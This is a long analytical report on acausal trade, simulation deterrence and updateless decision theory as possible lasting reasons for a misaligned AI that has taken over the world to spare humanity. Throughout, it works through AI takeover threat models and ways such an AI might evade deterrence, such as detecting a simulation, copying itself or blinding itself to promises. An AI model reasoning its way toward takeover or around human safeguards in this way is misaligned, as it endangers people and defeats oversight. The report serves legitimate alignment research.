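# Acausal trade as a lasting reason for an AI to preserve humanity

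## Why reasons to spare humanity can expire, and what acausal trade is

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The idea grew out of arguments about how a rational agent should act when other agents can predict it. Since 2007, writers on AI safety have used it to ask whether an AI that had taken over the world would have any reason to leave humans alive.

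The AI in these discussions is misaligned, meaning that its aims are not the ones its makers intended. In the standard example, it wants only paperclips and does not value human survival for its own sake. But in a distant region of space or another history of the universe, there may be agents who value humanity's survival and would make paperclips for an AI that spared humans. This report calls such agents payers.

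An AI with full power might also keep humans for instrumental reasons, as a means to something else it wants. Such reasons hold only while humans are the best means available. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addressed a list of them to future AIs, primarily unfriendly ones. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that expects to meet other fast-expanding civilizations could treat its makers with restraint to show that it is stable and predictable. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humans would almost never be the best means to a superintelligence's ends. In chess, for example, a team of a human and an AI beats a human alone but does worse than an AI alone.

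In 2023 Elon Musk said that his new company, xAI, would aim for a maximally curious AI, which would favour humanity because humans are more interesting than bare rock. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, replied that curiosity runs out. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to other experiments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that studying humans is worth 100 units to the AI in the first century, that each century of study halves the worth of the next, and that leaving the Earth to humans means forgoing 1 unit a century from other uses. The AI would still spare humans in the seventh century of study, which is worth about 1.6 units, but not in the eighth, which is worth only about 0.8.

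That schedule could be longer, because humans are evidence about what other intelligent species might be like, and an AI worried about aliens might take a very long time to exhaust the evidence. But this would be a reason to keep humans only if the AI learned more from them than from anything else it could build or simulate with the same resources. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations that use few resources. Another page of the supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, makes the same point about an AI that cared above all about truth, since free and healthy humans are an inefficient way to produce it.

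A reason of this kind expires, meaning it stops favouring an action once the agent learns more. Much of the interest in acausal trade comes from the hope that it provides a reason to spare humanity that will last as an AI learns more.

### Cooperation without contact

Explanations of acausal trade usually start with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between copies. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

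Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by its effects. Her choice has no effect on her twin, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for. Cooperating is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she cooperates, and each gets $1 million.

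Functional decision theory (FDT) also leads the twins to cooperate, but for a different reason. An agent following FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. Both twins compute the same function, so they need to compare only the two outcomes in which they make the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares liken them to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same sum even though neither affects the other. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation is merely statistical. If a bodily lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, an agent following standard EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision.

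Distant agents would be near-copies at best. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the decisions match more than 50.05% of the time. An FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because the CDT agent will defect whatever happens.

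An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior (its beliefs before it learned anything), even if it later learns that following the policy will leave it worse off. In the plain twin case there is nothing to learn, so it can play as an FDT agent does. But choosing a policy is not enough to secure cooperation. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, the agent must also treat its twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, and a proper account of that would need a formal theory of logical causality.

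Updatelessness matters when one twin learns the other's move before choosing. Suppose a coin toss decides which twin moves first, and the second hears the first one's move. If an EDT agent hears that her twin has cooperated, her own cooperation would give her no further evidence about that move, so she defects for the extra $1,000. The first mover foresees this and defects, and both end with $1,000. An updateless agent instead follows the policy she would have chosen before the toss. If both twins cooperate whether they move first or second, each gets $1,000,000. If their policy is to cooperate when first but defect when second, the first mover gets nothing and the second gets $1,001,000, an average of $500,500. An updateless agent therefore cooperates even after hearing that her twin has cooperated. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she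 will pay him once she is safe. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares apply it, similarly implies that she should pay.

An AI that has taken over the world already has power, and any reward for how it uses that power comes from agents who predicted what it would do.

Acausal trade extends this cooperation to strangers. According to *Acausal Trade*, an article on a community wiki, the partners don't need to resemble each other, share values or even know that the other exists, as long as each thinks the other's existence is probable enough. They might predict each other by simulation, by knowing each other's source code, or by working out what any powerful agent with certain goals would do. Backing out at the last moment doesn't help, because a good enough predictor would foresee that too. *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018) gives an example very close to the human case, in which one superintelligence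 wants to protect all sentient beings and another, in a different universe, wants paperclips. The one that wants paperclips leaves a small civilization alone, and in exchange the other turns one of its own uninhabited stars into paperclips.

The trade in that example works only if the other party has something worth giving and the AI values paperclips in places it will never see. An AI that cares only about its own surroundings would gain nothing from the trade.

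### Three kinds of uncertainty, and the weight of worlds

Whether such a trade lasts as the AI learns more depends on what the AI is unsure of. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the physical world, such as whether another civilization is expanding a billion light years away. The AI can reduce this uncertainty with better telescopes.

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several situations is one's own. Alexander retells a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a boxed AI tells its keeper that it has made a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message. The keeper may know how many copies there are and still not know whether he is one of them. If he considers himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. A newly powerful AI faces a similar uncertainty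 about whether its world is unsimulated or a simulation that payers are running.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. For example, Bloom and Demski ask in *Logical Uncertainty* whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The definition of pi already fixes the answer, but one half seems the right probability.

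Ordinary probability theory does not allow that probability of one half. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. The paper instead treats beliefs as prices in a market for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices without risking unlimited losses. Such a reasoner gives a far-off digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. Its prices converge as it thinks for longer, but never to 0 or 1 for statements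 that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, in parallel histories called Everett branches. Some writers go further and assume, with the physicist Max Tegmark, that every logically coherent universe exists, and that simpler ones in some sense exist more than the rest. Adding up values across these worlds requires a weight for each, called its measure. Quantum theory supplies the measure for branches, but there is no agreed rule for universes in general, so two AIs could agree about what exists and still disagree about the value of what is offered in a trade.

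A quantum coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others, so a loser in one branch can trade with winners elsewhere. A digit of pi is the same in every branch, so someone who loses a bet on it has no such winners to trade with. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* notes that the difficulty of AI alignment, or giving an AI the aims its makers intend, is likewise correlated across the multiverse. A 20% chance that humanity succeeds therefore does not mean that it succeeds in 20% of branches, as Soares points out in a remark reproduced in Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If the uncertainty is about whether the available methods can work at all, humanity may succeed almost everywhere or almost nowhere. In the bad case, the successful humans who would have rewarded the AI for sparing humanity have no measure in any branch. They exist only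 in a logical counterfactual, a supposition that some logical or mathematical fact were otherwise.

### The basic inequality

Let w be the weight of the worlds where payers hold resources, T what they pay there, and c the cost of sparing humans here. The weight may be a probability, if the AI does not know which kind of world it is in, or a measure, if it adds up paperclips across all worlds. Sparing humans earns T with weight w and loses c with weight 1 − w. A scope-sensitive AI, one that values paperclips in proportion to their number, spares humans if

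w × T > (1 − w) × c

which is the same as requiring w to exceed c / (c + T). Only payments that depend on the AI's choice count towards T. If payers would hand over the paperclips anyway, or cannot tell what the AI does, T is zero however generous they are.

In Matolcsi's proposal, humans who have solved alignment would simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI, and would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took over and left one planet to its humans. With T = 10 and c = 1, the AI needs w above one in eleven, or about 9%. At w = 0.2, sparing humans gains 2 planets in expectation and loses 0.8. If w drops to 0.02, the gain is 0.2 and the loss 0.98, and the offer fails unless it is raised above 49 planets. The formula shows how much the result depends on c, but not its real size, which was in dispute by 2022 and 2023.

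As an AI learns, w changes, but an AI that reasons well cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. For example, if w is 0.2 and a test will settle the question, w has a 20% chance of going to 1 and an 80% chance of going to 0. This average doesn't protect unsimulated humans when the question is whether the AI is in a simulation. The AI with power over them is itself unsimulated, so a conclusive test will always show it that no simulator is watching, and its w falls to 0. Matolcsi accepts that w will fall even without a conclusive test, because the further the AI spreads through space, the less plausible it becomes that anyone would bother to simulate so large a world.

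A logical discovery can end a trade that an unlucky coin toss would leave possible. After an unlucky toss, the branches where the coin landed the other way still exist, and an AI that values paperclips everywhere can still be rewarded with paperclips made there. But if all the parties that would reward the AI depend on a logical claim that turns out to be false, then no branch contains them.

### How a reason could outlast learning

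There seem to be four ways round this, and every proposal since 2007 relies on at least one of them.

An AI's reason to spare humans might grow stronger as it learns. In Alexander's picture, superintelligences work out the contents of other universes from first principles, and more computing power only improves their models. If trading partners who would reward the AI for sparing humans exist with enough measure, better models would make it more confident of that reward. But the trade would end if the AI found no such partners, or found that they had other plans for their resources.

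The relevant fact might be one that the AI can never learn. A simulator who controls all of an AI's evidence could perhaps keep it uncertain forever, and some mathematical statements can't be proved or refuted from the axioms in use. A fact that is merely hard to learn isn't enough, because an AI with a galaxy's resources could learn it. The lasting doubt must also be large enough to matter. If w stays at one in a billion, the offer must be about a billion times c.

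The AI might bind itself to an agreement before it learns something that would make it refuse. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an ordinary, causal case. Two great powers hold 10 units of resources each. The winner of a coming race would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1, while a treaty could give them 5,000 each. Each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources. At even odds, the race is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should be glad to sign the treaty. Once one of them puts its chances of winning above roughly 92%, it refuses an even split. Similarly, two researchers whose work depends on opposite answers to an unproved conjecture can insure each other, but only until someone settles it.

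The drawback of signing early is that the agent can no longer act on wisdom it gains later. The treaty also needs enforcement, because the side that pulls ahead has a strong incentive to break it. For enforcement, Matolcsi proposes that the AI rewrite its own code, before it becomes much smarter or better informed, so that it cannot harm humans after w has fallen.

An updateless AI would need no such device, since it keeps to the policy that looked best from its prior. The standard test is counterfactual mugging, in which the agent must decide whether to pay on a bet it already knows it has lost. Yudkowsky argues in a comment under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that such an agent learns freely and reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, contrary to the view some people have that it would fear information. Soto agrees, but thinks this only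 moves the difficulty to the prior, which now decides which facts the agent's actions should depend on. Agents with different priors may also choose incompatible policies. Humanity's survival then depends heavily on a prior that nobody chose with humans in mind. If that prior gives too little weight to those who would reward the AI for sparing humanity, an updateless AI will kill humans as readily as any other AI would.

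The claim being tested is that logical uncertainty makes an AI's reason to spare humans last. It has some appeal because no observation reveals a distant digit of pi or how hard it is to align a mind, whereas an AI can use telescopes to find that the sky is empty and may detect the limits of a simulation.

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence can work such things out by thinking, so it does not need to observe them. Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a conjecture for which mathematicians had evidence but no proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical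 arguments. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians confirmed that several checkers had accepted every step.

Some digits of pi are too far out for any computer ever to calculate, but a payer's existence is unlikely to depend on one of them. It is more likely to depend on how hard alignment is, which an AI in power would have practical reasons to find out. Matolcsi remarks in a footnote that an AI wanting to fix its own goals permanently would basically have to solve alignment. If so, the AI would resolve this logical uncertainty in the ordinary course of its work. Humans would then be safe only if the answer makes payers likely, if the AI bound itself while still uncertain, or if it is updateless about logic as well as about observations. The last condition is demanding. Another commenter under Soto's post would have an agent ignore observations when choosing a policy but update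 on the results of computations. An AI built that way would honour a bargain that depended on a coin toss, but would drop one that depended on a digit of pi once it had calculated the digit.

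## 2007 to 2014: rewards from simulators the AI cannot rule out

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter an AI that people could not stop. Writing on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, he suggested that humans who succeed with AI should later simulate the AIs that would have defeated them, and reward or penalize those AIs for their conduct. Matolcsi, who revived the scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, knew of no earlier proposal of this kind.

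### Nelson's promise

Nelson imagined two possible outcomes in 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI, one that serves human interests. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nothing anyone does beforehand can change the odds.

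In 2007, Nelson proposed publicly promising that, if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The copy runs until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it attacks, Nelson switches it off and it never finishes C. If it rewrites its own code to become friendly and works on C harmlessly, he lets it finish.

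The rogue AI of 2040 has read the internet, so it knows about the promise. The copy in 2050 would observe exactly what the AI observes, so the AI cannot tell which of the two it is. Sparing humanity may be its only way to finish the calculation, even though nobody in 2040 can stop the AI. The choice of goal helps Nelson's argument, because a calculation inside a simulation is still a real calculation. An AI that wanted paperclips might not count simulated ones, and would then need a reward outside the simulation.

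The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar threat in 2004, with a human villain called Dr. Evil in place of the AI. As Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not give in, and conceded that no human would accept such an argument. He hoped only that an AI might.

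Nelson added a second promise because a friendly AI would be better than he was at choosing promises. He would ask the AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made it. He turned this into an "Open Promise" on the same blog that others could join. It would bind people only if keeping it required about a hundred-thousandth of their resources or less, and if making it raised the expected value of humanity's future by at least that fraction. Lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would meet the second condition.

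The blog also gives an example in which Alice can build a friendly AI, but Bob would accidentally build AIXI instead. AIXI is an idealized reward-maximizing agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Nobody knows which of them is competent, so a coin toss decides who builds. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run AIXI, give it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off AIXI's reward unless AIXI leaves people reasonably free.

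If AIXI takes over without regard for people, its reward is 1 if it is unsimulated and 0 if it is in Alice's simulation. If it takes over but leaves people free, its reward is 0.999 in both cases. Let w be the probability that AIXI is in the simulation. Disregarding people then has an expected reward of 1 − w, so AIXI spares them when w is above 0.001. The threshold is low because AIXI keeps control of the world when it spares people and gives up only a thousandth of its reward.

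AIXI bases w on the length of the programs that could produce its observations, and each extra bit halves a program's probability. The two programs here are nearly the same, since both describe the same world up to the coin toss and differ only in whether they then pick out the first or the second powerful AI ever built. The deterrent would still work if the program for Alice's simulation were about ten bits longer, which would divide its probability by about 1,000.

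### Objections to the promise

Nelson thought of the scheme as a last line of defence, with a small but not negligible chance of working. Several of the dangers in Nelson's (2007) list, *Things that could go wrong*, involve an AI that never takes simulations seriously. It might destroy the world before it considers them, or its makers might be sure that their own world is real and program it to assume the same. Nelson called such an AI irrational in one sense, because AIs in its situation would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. This judges the AI by what it knew before learning whether it was simulated. An unsimulated AI still gives something up and gets nothing in return.

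An AI in power might also make simulated copies of itself. Suppose Bob's AIXI made a million copies with the same observations, and thought it was equally likely to be the original, any one of the copies, or the AI in Alice's simulation. Its chance of being in Alice's simulation would then be just under one in a million, far short of the 0.001 needed.

The AI would gain less by making itself unable to understand the promise before reading it. It would then take over and could expect 1 − w, which is less than 0.999 in every case where the promise would have deterred it. This holds only if Alice also penalizes AIs that have blinded themselves in this way. If she saw no point in penalizing them, the AI would do better to blind itself.

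Michael Vassar, commenting under Nelson's list, pointed out that the AI might find it more likely that its simulators reward something other than sparing humans. Gwern suggested that the AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its universe had a limit. Yudkowsky (1999) had already written, in a mailing-list exchange, that a smarter-than-human AI would almost certainly discover that it was in a simulation. If he was right, an AI that finds no sign of a simulation has good reason to think nobody will reward it.

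Vassar also doubted that humans could commit themselves to running the simulations once they had succeeded. By 2050 they would be safe, and they would gain nothing by simulating a rogue AI. They would be like the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already safe when the time comes to pay. In an updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson added that people might keep a vague promise in whatever way was most convenient and least effective. The simulations might also be too expensive, break future ethical rules about creating minds, or let a rogue AI escape.

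The 2012 list also weakens Nelson's worked example. A computable version of AIXI cannot act sensibly when it knows of computers as powerful as itself, and most good futures would contain such computers. Other AIs might ignore coercion as a matter of policy, or retaliate against it. Humans might also be unwilling to offer the AI enough if it values resources in proportion to their amount and even a small change of plan involves some minimum loss or risk.

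Under Nelson's scheme, the AI's designers only have to avoid building in the assumption that its world is real. The rest depends on humans keeping their word and on how the AI reasons about whether it is in a simulation. The AI's uncertainty about this is indexical, and the deterrent lasts only if the AI cannot resolve it. In the coin example, AIXI could still turn on people later, so they survive only while w stays above 0.001.

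The original message is stronger in this respect, because it requires the AI to rewrite its code to become friendly. An AI that did so outside a simulation would remain bound by the new code whatever it learned later. But an AI gives up much more by becoming friendly than by leaving one planet alone, and under the terms of the promise it can investigate first.

### Anthropic capture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it anthropic capture. Such an AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it behaves as it thinks the simulators would want, even if nobody has promised it anything.

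The doubt comes from Bostrom's simulation argument, which assumes that a technologically mature civilization could run astronomical numbers of simulations of its ancestors with a small fraction of its resources. Bostrom (2016), in *Are you in a computer simulation?*, concludes that at least one of three claims is true: species like ours almost always go extinct before reaching maturity, mature civilizations have almost no interest in running such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

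A newly built superintelligence has particular reason to be unsure whether it is in a simulation. It uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilization could simulate many like it with little of its computing power. This uncertainty should shrink as the AI spreads through space and takes more computing power to simulate.

How an AI responds to this doubt depends on its goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation. Cooperating with its makers would bring it a billion paperclips whether or not its world is real. Taking over would bring 10^30 if its world is real and none if it is simulated. If the AI values paperclips in proportion to their number, taking over has an expected value of 0.001 × 10^30, or 10^27 paperclips, so it takes over. It acts almost as if it were certain that its world is real, because its choice makes the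 most difference in that case.

Bostrom contrasts this with an AI that wants only a small amount of something, such as 45 virtual paperclips. It gains little from a whole universe, so its decision depends mainly on what would happen in the likely simulation. Such an AI might decline to take over even when no simulator exists. It could also be deterred at a very low w. If taking over would raise its chance of keeping the paperclips by only one in a million, but would lose them all in a simulation, a w slightly above one in a million is enough to deter it. The AI would still lose this reason to hold back if w fell below that level.

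The AI gives up more in Bostrom's example than in Nelson's worked example. Bostrom has it give up a takeover, which for a paperclip maximizer means giving up nearly everything it could have, while Nelson lets it keep the world and leave people free. An AI with unlimited wants could refuse Bostrom's trade and accept Nelson's, provided the simulators reward it with something it values.

To use anthropic capture, designers would give the AI a goal that modest resources can satisfy. The AI then has to estimate the probability that it is in a simulation and guess what the simulators reward. Bostrom considers the case where the AI expects rewards for cooperating with its creators, but the simulation argument gives it no particular reason to expect that. Vassar's objection to Nelson is stronger here, because the AI has no promise from which to infer what the simulators want.

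### A goal that makes an AI easy to trade with

Later in 2014, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposed a way to secure some human influence without making the AI doubt whether it is in a simulation. Designers who may not work out in time how to give an AI human values could instead give it a goal that makes it follow the lead of other superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them care about beings like us. Bostrom called this fallback the Hail Mary approach, after the long, desperate pass in American football.

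In the first version, the AI would copy the physical structures it believes alien superintelligences build. It would not know these exactly, so its designers would have to define what counts as a close copy. We see a large human as more similar to a small human than to a cylinder of the large human's size and mass, but a crude physical measure could rank the cylinder as closer. In the second version, the AI would do whatever it believes alien AIs would tell it to do if asked. Its designers would not have to define a close copy, but they would have to specify how to identify superintelligent agents in the AI's model of the world and how to put a hypothetical question to them.

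A third version, value porosity, uses acausal trade. Designers give the AI a wish that it can satisfy only in its own neighbourhood, but that other AIs can satisfy in theirs with few resources. For example, it might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Alien AIs make the file, and in return the AI gives them some influence over what it does. Alien AIs that care about the species that build AIs can use that influence to have it help the humans around it, because they know too little about those humans to help them directly.

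The porous value can sit alongside another goal. Let U1 be the main goal, for example the number of paperclips, and let U2 be the fraction of independently arising alien AIs that make a cookie. If U1 is positive, the AI maximizes

U = U1 × (1 + γ × U2)

plus a tiny term that keeps it interested in cookies when U1 is zero. The constant γ sets the importance of the porous value. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 10^11 galaxies. If trade raises U2 from 0 to 0.01, U rises by a factor of 1.001, so the AI would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8, to bring that about.

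Bostrom then assumes that the alien AIs capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values make up 1% of the decision power within that group. That would leave about 100 galaxies for the benefit of humans, far more than they need to survive. (He puts the total gain at 10^9 galaxies and the humans' share at a thousand, both ten times what his formula yields.)

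All this requires much more of designers than Nelson's proposal or anthropic capture does. A cookie has to be easy to program and take few resources to make, and a superintelligence should be able to guess it but a civilization like ours should not. The guess need not be exact, since a superintelligence could make a septillion different files. Bostrom explains why the human genome would be a poor choice, although it might seem to select partners with an origin like ours. In a sparsely populated universe, nobody else would have it. In a crowded one, almost any genome would be the cookie that some AI wants, so aliens could make arbitrary genomes and still find partners.

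Scoring the cookies is also difficult. If U2 were the fraction of regions that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 had a superintelligence, then no trade could change U2 enough to matter. If U2 were the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien AI could increase its influence by copying itself. Counting only superintelligences that arose independently would remove that incentive, but the AI would still have a reason to stop rivals from arising.

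A vast number of alien AIs might also compete for influence, and each one's share could then shrink until it was worth only the resources needed to make a cookie. Bostrom would therefore count only the nearest ones. If many AIs want the same cookie made, each can wait for the others to make it, so he would count a cookie only if aliens made it specifically to trade with this AI. Designers would have to express these rules in a form that the AI actually adopts as its goal, whereas developers now shape an AI's aims mostly through training.

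The AI would still have to work out which alien minds exist, what they want and whether they would keep their side of the trade. But it would not need to doubt that its own world is real, because it wants the cookies either way. It would also have a reason to protect its desire for cookies, since an AI usually achieves less of what it wants if its goals change. The desire would therefore last, but the reason to trade could still grow or vanish as the AI learned more about its possible partners.

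Bostrom lists as a precondition that acausal trade generally tends towards cooperation. His calculation also assumes that the remaining alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to humans. An alien AI that wanted humans gone could also make cookies and use its influence to push for their removal.

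## 2009 to 2017: bets on facts of logic

Nelson's promise and anthropic capture deter an AI only while it thinks its world may be a simulation. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, began to describe agents that would honour a bargain even when they were certain they were on the losing side. The claim that logical uncertainty gives an AI a lasting reason to spare humans depends on their theory.

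### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, and it comes up tails. Omega then asks you for $100, and nothing else depends on your answer. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

Ex ante, or judged by what you knew before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

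0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Ex post, once you know that the coin came up tails, paying simply costs you $100. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so nothing binds you to pay except the way you make decisions.

Nesov added a postscript that rules out one reason for paying. If this were a quantum coin, half of the branches would contain a version of you who receives $10,000 because you pay. He therefore asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch, so that practically no version of you receives the money, and that you will never meet Omega again.

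According to the forum's wiki entry on *updateless decision theory*, agents following CDT or EDT refuse to pay when Omega asks for the $100, even though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. An AI that has taken over the world is in a similar position. Sparing humans corresponds to paying the $100, and the $10,000 corresponds to the reward that humans would have given, in a world where they had kept control, to an AI of the kind that spares them.

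One commenter invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Others replied that once Omega has appeared, you know which predictor you are dealing with. But an agent that sets aside what it learned from the coin cannot so easily rely on Omega's appearance, and has to consider how likely each predictor seemed before either appeared. An AI would similarly have to weigh agents who would reward it for sparing humans against agents who would reward it for killing them.

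### An agent that pays

Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, set out what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In Dai's design, an agent is a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The universe is a larger program that runs the agent, perhaps in several places, and the agent may care about many such universes. For its current input, the agent considers each possible output, works out how all those universes would run if it gave that output, and picks the output with the best weighted total value across them.

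The agent still counts universes that its observations rule out. It uses its observations only to determine which input it is choosing an output for. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100, and Omega asks for it if the coin lands heads, rather than tails as in the original. The agent pays because paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

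Such an agent can still learn from evidence. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent has to state the probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score across all possible draw orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After three red balls and one white have been drawn, the agent says one third, as an ordinary Bayesian would. UDT departs from ordinary learning when the agent's action in one situation affects what it receives in another, as happens when a predictor is involved.

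To predict how a universe would run, the agent has to reason about mathematics it has not finished working out. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities in some unspecified way, and called logical uncertainty an open problem. The design does not prevent the agent's earlier calculations from affecting these probabilities. So an agent that pays on a coin flip after seeing the result might still refuse to pay on a bet about a calculation it has already done.

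### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

The following month, Nesov considered that case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega has found that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who pays when the digit is even.

It is hard to say what Omega is predicting here. The next digit is 5, so Omega owes you $10,000 if you would have paid on finding that it was even. But you will never find that, so Omega cannot get the answer by predicting your actual behavior. Nesov instead has Omega edit a copy of your program. Omega finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd, reverses the result, and runs the rest.

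Dai asked in the comments what Omega would do if the fact were that 1 is odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if some digit of pi were different, so the result depends on how Omega does the editing. There is an objective answer if Omega asks only what you would do if you were told that the digit was even, because it can run your program on that message. Nesov agreed that a belief as pervasive as 1 being odd would be hard to edit, but he thought that what a mind knows about one far-off digit comes from a single procedure, which Omega can change.

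Dai also suggested a reading that needs no impossible worlds. If Omega runs edited copies of an agent, the agent cannot tell whether its calculation came out even because the digit is even or because it is an edited copy. It should act as if it did not know the digit, and so pay. On this reading the uncertainty is really indexical, as in Nelson's scheme, and lasts only while the agent thinks a predictor may have tampered with its arithmetic.

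### The argument for a logical prior

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) described a case closer to that of humans and an AI. Omega looks up the millionth digit of pi. If it is odd, an AI that wants paperclips gets control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it is even, an AI that wants staples gets a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The digit turns out to be odd, and the paperclip AI checks the calculation. The staples AI then asks it to hand over control, because both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. At that point, the swap would have given the paperclip AI a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10, but now it would lose 10^10 paperclips and get none in return.

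*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for honouring such deals. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the logical version of Omega's offer, and the AI will receive any winnings and bear any losses. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Telling the successor to check the digit first would make no difference, because Omega asks only if the digit is even, so the request already reveals the answer.

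The AI is in effect deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If odd and even are equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, and it is worth taking whenever the chance of an odd digit is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. So the AI writes a successor that pays the $100, even though it will be as obvious to the successor that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4.

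An AI that thinks for longer is in the same position as one that writes a successor. If its later self refuses to honor the bargain, it violates the policy the AI would have chosen for it. To stay consistent, the AI needs what the post calls a logical prior, a fixed set of weights on mathematical claims that it keeps using to judge such bargains whatever it later proves.

A critic can reject the premise that an agent should always do what it would earlier have committed itself to do. On that view, the AI would have to honor the bet only if it had committed itself before learning the logical fact that decides it.

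Nesov had a different objection, which was that after a coin toss, both possible worlds still count, even though the agent knows which one it is in. But an agent that calculates a digit learns that one of the worlds was never possible, so nothing it could have gained there has any value. On that view, the paperclip AI should keep the universe. Dai asked what the AI should do if it heard of the arrangement before it could calculate the digit, and could replace itself with an AI that would hand over control. Dai thought an agent of his original design would accept. Nesov changed his mind more than once, and both were unsure when the exchange ended.

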